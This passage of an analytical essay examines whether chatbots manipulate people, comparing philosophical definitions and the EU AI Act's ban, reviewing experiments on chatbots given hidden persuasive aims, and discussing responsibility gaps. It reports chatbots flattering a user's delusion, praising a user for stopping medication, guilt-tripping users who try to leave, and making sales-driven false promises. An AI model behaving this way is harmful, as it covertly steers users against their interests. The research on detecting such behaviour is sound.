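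The test has counterexamples in both directions. A stranger who gives you wrong directions in good faith hasn't manipulated you, even though you would have rejected the route if you had seen a map. Now suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but wavers, and Irving guilt-trips her into keeping to her decision. She might well endorse the result, and Irving would then pass Tarsney's test, although his method was plainly manipulative. Klenk warns about AI systems that act as Irving does, which might use manipulative means to make people healthier or help them learn.

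Neither case would trouble Tarsney much, since he wants a standard that protects people from AI systems. Leading people to choices they would reject is a reasonable thing to regulate, but it is closer to "harmful influence" than to what people usually mean by manipulation.

### The ban in EU law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulation by AI systems that meets several conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It must do so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause somebody "significant harm" or be reasonably likely to.

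The words "or the effect" bring the ban closer to the intention-free accounts and to Tarsney's, since a company can break the law without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour. But "purposefully" seems to require an intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an intention could be attributed to an AI system based on the intentions of its designers or users, the purpose of the product, or effects that somebody should have foreseen. The last option resembles negligence, and would cover a company that kept rewarding longer conversations after learning how its companion achieved them.

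The Act's preamble addresses two of the philosophers' disputes. It covers techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so the influence doesn't have to be hidden. It also says that a company need not have intended the significant harm. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the ban, which don't bind courts. Under these guidelines, a system can manipulate people even if its provider or deployer didn't intend it to. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

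The harm threshold will exclude many cases. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, duration and reversibility, and the person's vulnerability. One late night with a companion chatbot would not meet the threshold. But the guidelines also consider cumulative effects, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* makes a similar point about platforms that hold people's attention. Each visit may take only the time someone would have spent on a chore such as laundry, but the visits can add up to years of scrolling. The philosophical accounts have no harm threshold, so a system can count as manipulative under all of them and still be legal under this article.

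### Verdicts on the four cases

The table applies the five accounts and the EU ban to what we know of the four cases.

| Test | Misstated fare rule | Endorsed delusion | Invented court cases | Companion's plea to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits weaknesses | No: nobody was exploiting a weakness | Only if someone meant to exploit his wish for agreement | No: nobody was exploiting a weakness | Only if a hidden purpose is enough |
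| Attempt to make someone fall short of ideals | No: there was no attempt | Only if someone meant to keep him deluded or flatter him undeservedly | No: there was no attempt | Yes, if the company meant users to feel unwarranted guilt |
| Influence indifferent to revealing reasons | No, unless the error served some goal | Yes, if the function of agreeing was to win approval | No, unless the errors served some goal | Yes, if its function is to prolong conversations |
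| Behaviour that exists because it bypasses reason | No: ignorance explains the error | Yes, if flattery's pull on people explains the agreement | No: ignorance explains the errors | Yes, if guilt's pull on people explains the plea |
| Movement away from considered choices | Yes, if he would have chosen differently | Yes, if he acted on it in a way he would reject when informed | Yes: he would not have filed the brief | Yes, if she would rather have left |
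| Article 5(1)(a) | No: no purposeful technique, and probably too little harm | Possibly, if the harm was serious and the technique counts as purposeful | No: no purposeful technique | Possibly, if the harm accumulates |

Each of the four cases is or could be manipulation on at least one of the five accounts, but none is manipulation on all five without further facts. The fare rule and the invented court cases are manipulation only on Tarsney's account. The delusion and the plea could be manipulation on any of the five, depending on how the behaviour came about and, on Tarsney's account, also on what the user would have preferred.

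Agreement is easiest to reach about the plea. Suppose internal documents showed that the company designed it to exploit users' guilt and hid this from them. If the user would rather have gone to bed, the plea would be manipulation on all five accounts, although defenders of Susser and colleagues might want to know how well the company hid its purpose. If the plea came from training and nobody designed it, the company would not be guilty of manipulation on the first two accounts, but the plea would still be manipulative on the next two.

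The delusion case is harder because the incentive is less direct. The chatbot may have agreed because earlier users and paid raters liked agreement, without being rewarded for its effect on this man. This doesn't seem to matter much on the intention-free account, just as a flower's scent evolved because it attracted earlier insects but still attracts the insect that arrives today. But if the chatbot agreed only because it misunderstood him or took his story for fiction, approval wouldn't explain its agreement, and the agreement wouldn't count as manipulation on that account.

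Perhaps no definition of manipulation will fit every example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that acts are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear examples, while Anne Barnhill thinks it is often more useful to identify the feature that people object to. Barnhill's advice seems sound for chatbots. If a judge knows that a company rewarded its companion chatbot for keeping people from leaving, she knows most of what matters, whether or not she calls it manipulation.

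### Whether a hallucination can be manipulation

On Tarsney's test, a plain hallucination, such as an invented birthday, is manipulative whenever it tends to lead people to choices they would reject if informed. Yet he also treats hallucination as a separate problem, a failure of capability that should decrease as systems improve, whereas manipulation may get worse. His definition doesn't preserve that distinction, which is another reason to read it as a standard for regulators.

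If Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that chatbots are indifferent to the truth, chatbots would seem to be indifferent to revealing reasons too. Everything they produce would then be manipulation on Klenk's account, including the correct fare rule.

Klenk can reply that manipulation has to aim at an effect on someone, and that predicting the next word doesn't. In 2024 he wrote that systems like ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output towards other goals. But developers were already using RLHF to train chatbots for approval, so this reply is not enough. A better reply is to ask whether that goal explains the particular error. The effect on people explains a wrong answer that raters reward because it sounds convincing, but not a guess that a model makes because its tests reward guessing.

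The content of a hallucination and its tone can therefore have different explanations. A model may invent a court case because it has no information about a real one, and present it confidently because raters favored confident answers. The invention would be simply a mistake, but the confident tone could be manipulative on accounts that don't require intention, and equally so if the answer happened to be right.

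It is rarely possible to tell from a single answer which explanation is correct, but a pattern of errors can make it clear. Suppose the airline's chatbot gave 100 wrong answers about refunds. If about half promised customers too much and half too little, ignorance would be enough to explain them. If 90 promised too much, and the imbalance appeared only after the airline had trained the chatbot to complete more sales, it would be reasonable to conclude that the chatbot made those promises because they sold tickets. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant showed a shift of this kind after its training. A customer may mistake errors like these for hallucinations caused by ignorance.

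A one-sided pattern doesn't prove manipulation, because the user may have asked for it. The cases the chatbot invented for the lawyer presumably all supported his client, but he would have been looking for cases that did. Proving manipulation would require evidence that the chatbot invented cases because they satisfied lawyers. One test would be whether it invented fewer before its developer trained it on users' approval.

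## Measuring manipulative influence and the effect of disclosure

It is hard to work out afterwards why a chatbot said something. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a chatbot a hidden aim and measuring how the chatbot affects people. Participants usually rate a statement from 0 to 100, talk to the chatbot, and rate the statement again. The difference between the two ratings is the belief shift.

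The researchers also need a control group, because people can change their minds for other reasons, such as having spent time thinking about the topic. Suppose people move 15 points towards a chatbot's hidden aim, while people who talk to an ordinary chatbot move 5 points in the same direction. The hidden aim then accounts for about 10 points. Whether those 10 points count as manipulation depends on the definition, since the chatbot with the hidden aim may have persuaded people with good arguments.

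### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested hidden aims in everyday chatbot conversations. Their study, PUPPET, had 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain. Each chose a question and rated a related statement. Someone who asked whether to start investing, for example, might rate the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. Participants then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

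For one group of participants, the chatbot had no hidden aim. For a second group, it had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the user dependent on it or serving a company's commercial interests. For a third, it had a prosocial hidden aim, such as giving support that left the user independent. Some participants in each group got a chatbot that had information about their personality and values, which made six conditions in all.

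Harmful aims produced larger belief shifts than prosocial ones, but the choice of statements may explain part of the difference. Someone who already doubts that risky investments are a good idea has more room to be talked into the idea than out of it.

Beliefs moved by almost 16 points on average, ignoring direction. But the median shift was near zero, so the typical participant hardly moved, while some moved a long way. A smaller replication with 115 people and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced shifts of almost the same size. Participants gave all their ratings straight after the conversation, so it is unknown whether the changes lasted. The conversations also avoided dangerous topics, and the effects could be quite different where more is at stake.

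Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could be used to estimate from a transcript how far someone's belief had moved. They tried nine automated scores, most of them designed to detect deceptive or manipulative language. Only a general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness was related to the size of the shift, and only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14. Language models did better when asked to predict the second rating directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but even the best was off by about 14 points on average.

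A court may therefore be able to identify flattery or pressure in a chatbot's messages, but it could only guess how much those messages changed the user's mind. In the delusion case, even a very flattering transcript wouldn't show that the flattery made the delusion worse.

### Whether manipulative tactics work

In a larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the use of manipulative tactics from their success. They ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind on the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investment and food supplements.

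About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had a covert goal but was told not to deceive or invent anything. The rest read a set of cards that favoured one side. The cards are a demanding control because they also give people one-sided information, so any extra influence a model has must come from the conversation.

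The researchers also tested whether people would act on their new beliefs. After discussing a policy, for instance, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The group didn't exist, but participants only learned that afterwards.

In the policy experiments, an AI judge looked for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other model. Both models changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly.

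The results varied by topic. On investment, both models again did better than the cards, and the model instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs people already leaned towards. On supplements, the model without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training made it duller on health, and that the cards were more convincing there because they looked like reviews from other people. Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so results from one country may not hold in another.

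Some tactics may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when a conversation contained appeals to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it contained attacks on some other group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. The experiments also didn't cover companionship, where a user may care about the chatbot and guilt may work much better.

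The second model is interesting for the definitions of manipulation because it had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive, yet it was often as effective as the model told to manipulate. Susser and colleagues could point to the hidden goal as evidence of manipulation, and Klenk could ask whether the model chose its arguments to reveal reasons or only to win. But the model would look fairly harmless if judged by a count of guilt trips and false promises.

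### Goodbyes on companion apps

In these experiments the researchers supplied the hidden aim, whereas *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines what commercial companion apps already do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had a GPT model play a human user on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four replies from the companion, the simulated user sent an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the companion's next reply. They collected 200 of these replies from each app, 1,200 in all.

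Two people read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. In one, the companion implies that leaving will hurt it, as happened in the companion case. In another, it presses the user with questions that seem to demand an answer. In a third, it carries on as if the user had not said goodbye, which makes leaving feel rude even though the reply contains no false statement or explicit appeal to guilt.

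The method shows what the apps send, but because no human was trying to leave, it can't show how many people would have stayed. It also doesn't show whether a company designed the behaviour or training produced it.

### What users notice and excuse

People might need little protection from such tactics if they could easily spot them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven situations, each based on a real incident. For each situation, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one and said whether either felt manipulative or deceptive.

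Participants spotted obvious violations more often than subtle ones. Thirty-one of the 34 participants objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexual with a 14-year-old, and the same number noticed when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting with a list of products to buy. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed an answer padded to keep the user reading. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were not clearly better at noticing violations.

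People missed manipulation when it looked like good manners, when they were concentrating on a task, or when they trusted the chatbot more than themselves. In one situation, similar to the delusion case, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and are on a spiritual path, and the chatbot says it is proud of them. One participant found this heart-warming. She felt deceived only after she read the neutral reply, which recommended talking to a doctor, but someone alone with a chatbot has no second reply to compare.

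Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases (18 per cent) where they had recognised the manipulation. Some enjoyed the flattery even though they didn't quite believe it, and one thought an unexpected intimate question made the chat more fun. On Tarsney's account, these participants may not have been manipulated if they would still endorse their choice after thinking it over.

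The 310 cases imply that people recognised 83 per cent of the manipulative replies, but Shi and colleagues also report an average of about 7.5 out of 11 per person, or 68 per cent. Either figure is probably too high for ordinary life, where nobody asks users to look for manipulation. The participants were also young and used chatbots regularly.

### Flagging manipulation as it happens

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM that points out manipulative tactics during a conversation, and tested it on 488 people in the United States. These warnings are much more specific than a general notice that chatbots can make mistakes.

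Everyone asked for advice from the same chatbot, which had a harmful hidden aim based on those in PUPPET. About half used an ordinary chat window. The rest saw a notice after the third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small label under each suspect reply showed whether the pressure it used was emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, how it might work on them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

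| Average result | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the hidden aim, in points out of 100 | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Rise in confidence in one's own rating, in points out of 100 | 11.15 | 10.73 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Agreement that the advice was biased, from 1 to 7 | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The flags cut the average belief shift by 78 per cent. They also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than their opinion of its competence, which seems reasonable, since a manipulator can be very competent. People's stated willingness to act on the advice fell too, though by less than their trust in the chatbot's intentions.

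Even when they could see the flags, users confronted the chatbot about its motives in under 5 per cent of their messages, and about 40 per cent of their messages contained no resistance. Users who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its aim. This may be because going along made them easier to persuade, or because those who were already persuaded saw no reason to argue.

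The biggest limitation is that DISARM's interface took its flags from the chatbot's own plan, which set out each tactic before the reply was written, so the system didn't have to detect anything. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, the method failed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two of the researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other, and a language model scored between 0.01 and 0.11 with them. A browser add-on that had to work from the text would therefore do little better than chance, and even the human labels would be open to dispute.

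The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people who see flags resist only manipulation or become suspicious of everything, or whether a false flag makes them reject good advice. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had persuaded them after a notice told them it was manipulative. The result is good evidence that accurate, specific warnings can work, but it doesn't establish that they improve people's judgment.

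General trust in AI fell in both groups. Smith and colleagues attribute this to talking with a manipulative chatbot, but they asked about general trust only after telling everyone what the chatbot had been doing, and that explanation alone could have lowered it. Belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among participants who had seen the flags. Some loss of trust would be an improvement for people who trust chatbots too much, but these participants had used one chatbot built to mislead them, which is little evidence about the one they use at home.

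Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt more pressure to follow an adviser's recommendation after learning that the adviser had a conflict of interest, even though they trusted the adviser less. They also worry that flags could reassure users that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system, when leaving would be best. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether flags help people end the conversation.

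Klenk's complaint about teaching users to spot manipulation also applies here, because the user still has to resist it. Smith and colleagues accept this, and think the system itself should drop its hidden aim when a user objects or asks for the other side of the argument. If a company can read its chatbot's plan well enough to flag a guilt trip, it could presumably block the message.

### Extreme transparency

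Tarsney proposes two safeguards that would apply far beyond individual chatbot conversations. The first, "extreme transparency", goes further than laws requiring labels on AI-generated content. Anyone publishing such content would also have to disclose which version of which model produced it, the prompt used, and the full output before any editing. A code on the text could link to this information.

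Disclosing which model was used lets people find out whether it has a record of misleading readers. Disclosing the prompt shows whether somebody asked it to mislead, and disclosing the unedited output shows whether, say, a political campaign cut the caveats from an otherwise fair answer. In PUPPET and DISARM, disclosing the prompt would have revealed the hidden aim at once, because the researchers had written it there.

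But a prompt contains only the instructions somebody wrote. If a companion learned to plead with departing users because training rewarded long conversations, its prompt might contain nothing worse than "be a warm and caring friend". The endorsed delusion may have come from training on approval, in which case disclosure would show only the user's own messages and a harmless set of instructions. Extreme transparency could expose this kind of manipulation only if it covered what the developer rewarded in training.

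Tarsney recognises that enforcement is also difficult. A durable watermark is hard to hide in a long essay, and a whole prompt may be impossible to encode in a few sentences. He prefers that AI companies keep records that others can use to check a suspect text. That could work while a few companies control the dangerous models and can cut off customers who break the rules. It works much less well once people can download a capable model and run it themselves, because those most eager to deceive would have the most reason to do so.

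Disclosure would also reduce people's privacy. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a difficult letter to a relative may have told it things they never meant the relative to read. A rule that applied only to advertisers and political campaigns would avoid most of this problem, but it would not cover most private conversations with chatbots.

### Defensive systems

Few people would read the prompts behind everything they see, so Tarsney's second proposal is to have defensive AI systems do it. These systems would check AI-generated statements, add the context a reader needs, and track which models and organisations regularly mislead people. For example, a note on the car advertisement could mention the competitor's more credible safety award.

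The training target comes from his definition of deception. Researchers would find out what people conclude about a question after seeing the evidence and taking time to think, then train the system to write notes that bring readers closer to those conclusions. Testing every model directly on people would take thousands of hours of work per model, and customers can cheaply produce new variants. A defensive system would need that effort only once per generation of AI.

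A system trained to recognise manipulative wording would often flag conversations that changed nobody's mind and miss those that did. Tarsney's system would address this problem, one of those PUPPET exposed, by learning from effects on people. But the predictions in PUPPET show that a model's estimates of those effects can be rough.

Tarsney thinks defenders have a natural advantage, because a liar must keep the story consistent and hope the listener doesn't come across the evidence, whereas someone telling the truth can present it. This may hold over a long investigation, but it seems doubtful for a short chat. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an assistant that always argued for wrong answers persuaded people about as often as one that was always right, as long as nobody told people the correct answers.

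Tarsney proposes giving defenders a more dependable advantage, full information about the systems they monitor. DISARM supports this proposal, since its flags worked with access to the chatbot's plan and the attempt to do without it failed. If defensive systems need such access, one made by an outsider may be of little use unless companies have to open their systems to it. A plan is also less informative if it is dishonest, and it would contain no evidence of deception if a chatbot misled its users without planning to.

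The notes could mislead people too. Tarsney accepts that a defensive system must not hallucinate, and that a government should require one only if it has very strong assurance that the system's training was politically neutral. Even an accurate system would encourage the unquestioning trust that Nguyen describes. Readers who stopped checking the chatbot because it was usually right could stop checking the notes for the same reason, and might take the absence of a note as a guarantee.

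Tarsney calls his approach "minimal paternalism" because it answers misleading speech with more speech instead of banning it. Some will object that nobody should have to publish criticism of their own speech, or to read such criticism. He thinks the burden is justified because AI is improving faster than people can learn to be suitably sceptical of it. He also considers notes on all AI-generated content much less objectionable than notes that officials attach to views they dislike.

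Notes would help most when the user lacks a fact. A link to the airline's actual refund rule would have saved the customer his money, and a note saying that the decision did not exist would have kept the lawyer from relying on it. The user with the delusion might read a note and decide that its author was part of the plot. A note on the companion could say that the program has no feelings and that the company earns more when people stay, but a user who already knows both things might still find it hard to end the conversation.

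## Deciding whether anyone can be held responsible

Warnings and notes come too late for someone who has already lost money. The airline customer bought a ticket because of a false sentence from the airline's chatbot. He may reasonably want to know who is to blame, but this is hard to answer because no person wrote the sentence.

### Knowledge and control

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, sets out the usual requirements for blame. A person must have caused the harm and meet two further conditions. The control condition is that it was in some sense up to her whether the harm happened. The epistemic condition is that she knew, or should have known, that what she did could cause it. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase is not to blame, because he had no control over what he did. Nor is a host who unknowingly poisons a guest with food from a mislabelled jar, unless the food smelled so odd that he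 should have suspected something.

These conditions are usually easy to apply to ordinary machines, as Andreas Matthias explains in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Everyone knows what a candle does, so a man who burns his house down with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the man had no reason to expect an explosion. The operator of a more complicated machine learns from its manual what it will do, which gives him control over it and therefore responsibility for it.

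Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. The makers of a learning machine don't write the rules it follows. It acquires them from examples or by trial and error, and nobody can read them off the finished neural network.
3. Many of these machines go on learning in use, so their behaviour comes to depend on surroundings that the makers never saw. Some mistakes are unavoidable, because the machine learns by trying things out.
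4. The operator often can't make up for this by supervising the machine, which may have better information than he does, work too fast for him, or be too expensive to watch.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody meets the conditions of responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually become as short as possible overall, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias calls this problem the responsibility gap. He thinks we can't give up learning machines because we depend on them too much, so we will have to address the gap in both morality and law.

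### A sentence that nobody wrote

An airline's chatbot generated a sentence wrongly promising a customer a refund after his flight, and everyone involved seems to have an excuse. No person wrote the sentence or checked it before the customer read it. The developer's engineers had probably never thought about this airline's refunds, and the airline's staff presumably expected the chatbot to give the real rule. The customer had no particular reason to doubt what he read.

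But Matthias's argument doesn't fit chatbots perfectly, because the elevator changes as it runs, while a language model normally doesn't learn from its conversations. Bertina and Shakeri point out that the model's reply depends on fixed numerical weights, the text it is given, and some randomness in choosing words. Unlike the elevator's manufacturer, the developer can therefore test the same system that customers will use.

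The third step is therefore weak for chatbots, but they are unpredictable for another reason. Klenk notes that questions of responsibility for earlier AI systems usually concerned a well-defined task, such as medical diagnosis, while people use generative systems for all sorts of everyday communication and planning. Developers cannot test every question people might ask.

The fourth step is also weaker here. Matthias discusses a system for detecting lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available, so requiring an expert to confirm each diagnosis would defeat its purpose. An airline, by contrast, has plenty of people who know its refund rules. If it leaves the chatbot's answers unchecked to save money, its managers had full control over that decision.

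### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*) think Matthias identified only one of several gaps. They distinguish four forms of responsibility, any of which can be missing when the others are present. The last column applies their distinctions to chatbots.

| Form of responsibility | What it involves | Whether a misleading chatbot opens a gap |
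|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong, because of one's intention, knowledge or control | Yes, if everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | Partly: nobody can fully explain the model's choice of words, but people can explain why they used it |
| Public accountability | A public body's duty to explain its actions to the public | Only if a public body uses the chatbot, for instance to advise people on benefits |
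| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared goals | Yes, if the people who build or run it don't see preventing false beliefs as their job, or can't do it |

Gaps in culpability existed before AI. In a large bureaucracy, many people may each contribute a little to a harm that none of them could have predicted or prevented. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think such gaps matter partly because people who can always escape blame have less incentive to be careful. Victims may also go without compensation, or look for a scapegoat.

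Their example of a gap in moral accountability is a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to her patient because it came from an opaque program. The lawyer was in a similar position if a judge asked why he had cited a case and he could only answer that a chatbot had supplied it. Some of this opacity exists because companies keep their data and engineering secret from competitors. They could close that part of the gap by disclosing more.

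The gap in active responsibility arises before anything has gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that limiting its harmful effects is not her job. Others know their duty but lack the training to fulfil it or can't resist pressure from their superiors. This gap seems especially important for chatbots because it can produce the gap in culpability. If an airline never gives anyone the job of checking what its chatbot says about refunds, every employee can later truthfully say that checking it wasn't their job.

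### Whether negligence is enough

The simplest reply to Matthias is that people can be to blame for what a chatbot says without having foreseen the particular sentence. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child, if any, he will hit, but he is to blame if he hits one. Likewise, anyone who puts a chatbot in charge of customer questions can foresee that it will sometimes make up a rule, even if nobody can foresee which one.

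Matthias anticipated a reply like this in a footnote. He grants that a manufacturer might know that 97 per cent of its elevators work almost optimally, but he denies that a statistic helps with responsibility, since it doesn't guarantee that a machine won't err. That seems wrong, because a statistic can give people reason to take precautions, and negligence requires no more than that. Elsewhere he concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is close to the main one for the airline's customer.

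Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 questions about fares and gets 3 per cent of them wrong. Comparing each answer with the published rules would cut the errors to 0.5 per cent at little cost. Without that check, the chatbot gives 3,000 wrong answers instead of 500. The airline's managers could have prevented 2,500 of these errors, even though they couldn't have predicted any particular one. A customer who got a wrong answer doesn't know whether the check would have caught it, but there is a five in six chance that it would have.

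Even if the airline compares the answers, 500 customers still get wrong ones, and perhaps nobody is to blame for those. So holding people responsible for negligence narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe, think we can tolerate the remaining gap. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept this as long as the risk is as low as technically feasible, both overall and for each person.

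Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have agreed on standards for bridges, but people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care in designing and using AI. The objection has less force for invented court cases, since a program can look up whether a case exists, than for the delusion, since it is unclear how reliably a chatbot can recognise one and what it should then say. But a developer that has seen a model become too flattering, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can't call the general problem unforeseeable if it happens again.

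Philosophers also disagree about what makes ignorance blameworthy. Goetze contrasts the views of Michael Zimmerman and George Sher. Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for not knowing something only if their ignorance goes back to an earlier act that they knew was wrong. Sher thinks they can be to blame without ever having been aware of doing wrong, if their ignorance came from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions. Suppose a manager launched the chatbot without testing it because it never occurred to her that it might make things up. She is blameless on Zimmerman's view but may be to blame on Sher's. If Zimmerman is right, it would be hard to defend Simon's case for holding companies responsible for negligence as well as ill intent, since many careless people never notice that they are being careless.

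### Denying or accepting the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that the gap exists, because he thinks moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology. He therefore disagrees with both pessimists, who want to restrict AI because of the gap, and optimists, who hope to bridge it. In the Philosophical Disquisitions interview *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, he discusses three "faces" of responsibility. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects what she is like or cares about. She is answerable if others can ask for her reasons, and accountable if they can fairly blame or sanction her.

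Some form of responsibility usually remains in the airline case. If the airline launched an untested chatbot to save money, that reflects its priorities, and its managers can explain the decision even if nobody can explain the chatbot's sentence. Tigard is therefore right that responsibility hasn't disappeared, but the gap in blame that Matthias described remains. If the managers took every reasonable precaution, they can answer all the customer's questions and still not deserve his resentment.

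*Responsibility gaps and technology: Old wine in new bottles?* argues that much of this dispute repeats an older one about reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. People who think responsibility is mainly about when resentment is fair will see a gap wherever nobody deserves resentment, while those who give these feelings a smaller role may see no gap.

Kiener (2025) goes further than Tigard and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This is plausible for chatbots because so many people are involved in them. But an abundance can frustrate the customer as much as a gap if each of those people refers him to another.

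By contrast, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that some are welcome. Some decisions involve a serious moral loss whatever one chooses, and leaving them to a machine can spare a person that burden. This argument may have merit for decisions such as allocating scarce medical treatment, but it doesn't excuse a false fare rule, because stating the rule correctly would not have required anyone to make a tragic choice.

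### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze accepts that often nobody deserves blame for what an autonomous system does, but denies that this frees its makers of all responsibility. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt, and help clean up, even though they didn't do it. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

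Goetze explains this through "moral entanglement". The parents did a lot to shape how their child behaves, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. He also mentions Bernard Williams's case of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would find it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander.

On this view, computing professionals have a similar relation to the systems they build. Even if a model learns its behaviour from data, people chose the data, decided what to reward, and judged when the training was good enough. They are also well placed to anticipate and correct harm. After a harmful error, they should therefore apologise, help compensate the victim, explain what happened, and change the system or how they work. Goetze includes people who deploy a system, because they determine its inputs. The airline's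 managers are therefore entangled too.

Goetze's account applies even to the 500 errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented, which the negligence reply leaves out. But Goetze thinks entanglement is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity. An engineer who sees her job only as a source of income might then owe the customer less than a colleague who is devoted to the work, even though they built the same thing. Goetze could reply that the professional role matters, not how someone feels about it. Even so, hundreds of people may have worked on the model, and an apology from each of them would do little for the customer. The companies have the money and the records, so it makes sense to direct most of these demands at them.

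*Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) distinguishes three ways of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. The airline could assume an obligation to refund the customer, and pay him, without accepting that anyone was at fault.

The law already separates payment from blame in some areas. For example, if a cow wanders off and damages a neighbour's property, its owner may have to pay even if he did nothing wrong. Goetze objects that extending such rules to AI would leave open what we should think of the person who pays. That is true, but a customer who has been compensated and given an honest explanation may not much care whether anyone deserves blame.

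An explanation can be harder to provide than compensation. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) observe that developers can't see how a model reaches its conclusions, users can't fully control it, and organisations often struggle to trace its decisions afterwards. They want at least one person to have real control over the outcome and enough understanding to use it. Their method has designers list what the system does, who works with it and where no one might be responsible, and write down what human oversight is needed. In a small trial, experts gave the resulting documents higher average ratings than those from a standard method on six of seven measures. Most participants were students, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real industrial project. But the basic idea is sound, because an airline that names someone to oversee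 refund answers can ask that person for an explanation when an answer is wrong.

All this assumes that someone can answer for the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep running after their owner has died, or whose owners hide behind anonymous shell companies. Nobody can then explain what the agent did or compensate its victims. None of the four cases is like this, but the possibility is a practical reason to ask whether a system could be responsible for its own actions.

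### Whether the system itself could be responsible

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't bear moral responsibility. To be responsible, he says, an agent must be able to make commitments, as a person does when they intend to keep a promise and can later admit to having broken it. The agent's thoughts must therefore mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to recognise its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a cold room is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's words. A model may generate a statement that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in the next, without treating either as binding.

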